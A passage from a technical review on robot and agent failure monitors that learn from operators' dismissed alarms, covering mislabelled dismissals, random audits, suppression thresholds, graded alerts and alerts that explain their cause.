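*ARMADA* (2025) likewise uses a failure detector to call for help and trains the robot on the corrections, which lets one person share control of several robots. None of these systems learns mainly from dismissed alarms, so they support only part of the original proposal.

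### Hurried and conflicting answers

A dismissal can mean that the operator checked the robot and found nothing wrong, or only that the operator was busy. *Veritas-RPM* (2026), a paper on remote patient monitoring, cites work in which clinicians overrode more than 90% of the alerts from some decision-support systems. A filter trained on such responses would learn from the alerts clinicians dismissed in haste as well as those they dismissed after consideration.

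When failures are rare, a check of the labels' overall accuracy can easily miss the damage. Suppose operators receive 510 alarms, ten of them real, and hurriedly dismiss three of the real ones along with all 500 false ones. Of their 503 dismissals, 99.4% are correct, but the program has learned that 30% of the failures are harmless.

A panel could offer separate buttons for "checked, no action needed" and "not now", and the program could train only on the first. The program could also wait until the run ends and correct the label if the robot failed. These *delayed outcome labels* would catch the three mistakes above, but only if something other than the robot's own report establishes the outcome.

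Taking control is also an imperfect signal. *ROVE* (2026) treats people's corrections of humanoid robots as mixed in quality because these robots are hard to steer remotely. Operators may also disagree about when to step in. One may take over as soon as a cup slips, while another waits to see whether the robot recovers. The framework of Das, Islam and colleagues assumes an analyst who can give the true label for any case, and two operators who give different answers cannot both meet that assumption.

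Disagreements about facts need different treatment from disagreements about preferences. The outcome can settle for everyone whether the cup fell, but whether an operator wants to hear about a cup that slipped without falling is a preference, which can differ from one panel to the next.

Companies can also have the program propose changes and let people decide. *AlertGuardian* (2026) describes a large cloud-computing system where the program proposed more than 300 changes to alert rules and engineers adopted nearly 100. Together with continued refinement, the adopted changes removed over 50,000 false alerts a day. A fully automatic version would also have made many changes that the engineers did not adopt.

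### Missing feedback after suppression or an early stop

Once a monitor suppresses a kind of alarm, operators no longer judge alarms of that kind. If the monitor has wrongly learned that a weak grip is harmless, no later dismissal or intervention will correct the mistake. But the robot keeps working, so a delayed outcome label may still reveal it.

Another safeguard is a random audit, in which the monitor shows operators a random share of the alarms it would have suppressed, without marking them. In the fleet whose filter discards 450 benign anomalies a day and, on average, one failure every two days, auditing one in ten would take operators about two and a quarter hours a day, at three minutes per alarm. They would find a wrongly suppressed failure about once every 20 days. Audits can therefore reveal a filter that often makes mistakes, but they are slow to find rare ones.

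Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, show how to learn from answers that arrive only some of the time. Applied to alarms, their method changes the adaptive threshold rule to

*λ*<sub>new</sub> = *λ* + (*γ*/*p*)(*e* − *α*) when an answer arrives, and leaves *λ* unchanged otherwise

where *p* is the probability of receiving an answer. If operators audit one case in ten, each answer moves the threshold ten times as far, to make up for the nine that nobody checked. The long-run guarantee still holds, but the threshold moves in larger jumps. The rule fails if *p* is zero, which is exactly the situation of a suppressed alarm that nobody audits.

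Zhao and colleagues tested the rule on stock prices and electricity data, then on a simulated robot and a real arm that wiped a surface with a sponge. On the stock prices, the rule stayed close to its target even when the program received only 10% of the true values. In the robot tests, the true values were an expert's movements, not verdicts on alarms. The experiments therefore support the statistics behind random audits, but they do not show how well audits of suppressed alarms would work.

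When an alarm stops the robot, no one sees how the run would have ended. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) got around this in simulation by saving the complete state of the robot and its surroundings every few steps, then restarting from the same state with and without an intervention. They did this 128,340 times with two robot policies.

The restarts show that even a known outcome is an imperfect label. In one set of 481 runs, 66 failed. Of those 66, 14 contained a moment from which the robot would have succeeded at least half the time if left alone. The number rose to 34 when a scripted recovery movement was also available. An alarm at such a moment signals a risk of failure, and the run's actual outcome is only one of those possible.

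Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also calculated how many false alarms a monitor can raise before it wastes more time than it saves, if every alarm makes the robot stop and start again. Even a detector that recognised every failure immediately could wrongly stop only 2.0 to 3.3% of successful runs. This limit falls roughly in proportion to the odds of failure, so it would be only about 0.02% for a robot that failed once in 1,000 runs. None of the real monitors did better than never intervening. But every failure in these simulations was a timeout, so stopping early could only save time, and many more false alarms could be justified for a robot that might injure someone.

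Replaying a run is harder outside a simulator, though Shangguan and colleagues did this with objects on a tray. Operators could instead let a few randomly chosen flagged runs continue, but only where failure would do little harm.

### How many dismissals justify suppression

The master's thesis *Reducing uninteresting anomalies* (van de Werken, 2025) retrains detectors on anomalies that users have called uninteresting. It creates artificial variations of these examples and adds them to the normal training data. About 50 examples were enough for good results on security and medical data, and in favourable conditions the retrained detectors classified more than 90% of uninteresting anomalies as normal. The method worked well only when those anomalies differed clearly from the interesting ones.

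Fifty examples may be enough to train a detector but too few to show that suppression is safe. If operators dismiss *n* similar alarms and none was a real failure, the true share of failures among such alarms could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. That limit is about 6% after 50 dismissals and 3% after 100.

Checking an alarm is worthwhile when its chance of being real exceeds *c*/*B*, the cost of a check divided by the benefit of a prompt response. Suppression therefore needs about

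*n* > 3*B*/*c*

dismissals without a failure. If a check takes one minute and a prompt response saves 30, about 90 are enough. If a missed failure does as much harm as 10,000 minutes of checking, the program needs 30,000, and a robot may never produce that many similar alarms. This gives engineers a way to decide which alarms a monitor may never suppress. A person entering the path of a heavy arm would belong on that list however often operators had dismissed the alarm.

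The factor of 100 in Das, Wong and colleagues' formula gives partial protection when a rare failure resembles many dismissed cases. Because the formula averages the penalties within each group, one confirmed failure can outweigh a hundred or even a thousand dismissals. The factor protects only against failures that somebody has already recognised. Das, Wong and colleagues did not test a list of alarms that a program may never suppress, and neither did Liu and colleagues with either of their robot systems.

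If a team counts only the alarms removed, a feedback loop will appear to improve even when it suppresses real failures. The review *Physical AI* (2026) recommends judging human feedback loops by measures that include safety incidents, how often people take over, and how many rare events the loop captures.

### Graded alerts

Instead of suppressing a doubtful alarm, a monitor can show how likely it is to be real. In the fleet with the filter, operators receive 50 false alarms and 9.5 true ones a day. Suppose the monitor can divide them into two levels:

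| Level | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely failure | 8 | 8 | 50% |
| Possible failure | 1.5 | 42 | 3.4% |

With a single alarm level, each alarm has a 16% chance of being real, and the operator has no reason to answer one before another. Adding a second level lets the operator answer the 16 likely failures first. The total workload stays the same unless the operator skips the lower-level alarms, which would save over two hours a day but miss three failures every two days.

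*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) reports a similar division for software agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps. At a strict threshold, the monitor caught 11.3% of failures with no false alarms, which would suit an automatic restart. At a looser threshold, it caught 85.2% of failures and 86.4% of its alarms were correct, which would suit an alert to a person. The researchers replayed recorded runs, so they did not test how people respond to the two levels.

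Experiments with people are less encouraging. Wickens and Colcombe found that three alert levels helped student pilots no more than two did. Staff in the Swedish emergency departments confirmed the most severe alarms much faster than the others, but those levels showed how serious the problem was, not how likely the alarm was to be true. A robot's panel may need to show both, because a small chance of injury can matter more than a high chance of a dropped screw.

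A displayed probability is also useful only if it is accurate. Operators who check 16 alarms marked "50%" every day have 320 outcomes after 20 days, enough to verify the figure to within about six percentage points. A new workshop or a retrained policy can later make the figure wrong, and operators who have learned to ignore the lower level may then miss failures that the monitor has ranked too low.

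### Alerts that show their cause

An alert that names its cause can be quicker to check. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a soldering robot with detectors for eight kinds of anomaly, including foreign objects, improperly inserted cables and lighting changes. Each detector starts either an automatic recovery or a specific request to the operator. The researchers added these detectors after the robot's factory run of 108 motors, so that run does not show how operators respond to them.

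Quicker checks also make less precise alarms worth showing. If showing the cause and a camera image cuts a check from one minute to ten seconds, and a prompt response still saves 30 minutes, the minimum precision that justifies a check falls from 3.3% to about 0.6%. Most of the fleet's unfiltered alarms, at 2% precision, would then be worth checking.

Naming the cause in an alarm can also make an operator's dismissal more informative. If an operator dismisses "spray on the lidar", the program can suppress later alarms about spray without suppressing those about a lidar that has come loose. Das, Islam and colleagues' framework shows the analyst an interpretation of each anomaly before asking for a label. Van de Werken argues that users need to understand why a detector flagged a case so that they don't label an important anomaly as uninteresting, but she leaves tests with experts to future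 work.

A wrong explanation could make operators less careful. The *Guardian* model often misdescribed the images before giving a wrong verdict. An operator who reads only such a description may dismiss a real failure in seconds, and the program will then learn from that dismissal. Showing the camera image and the raw reading beside the explanation gives the operator a chance to catch the mistake.
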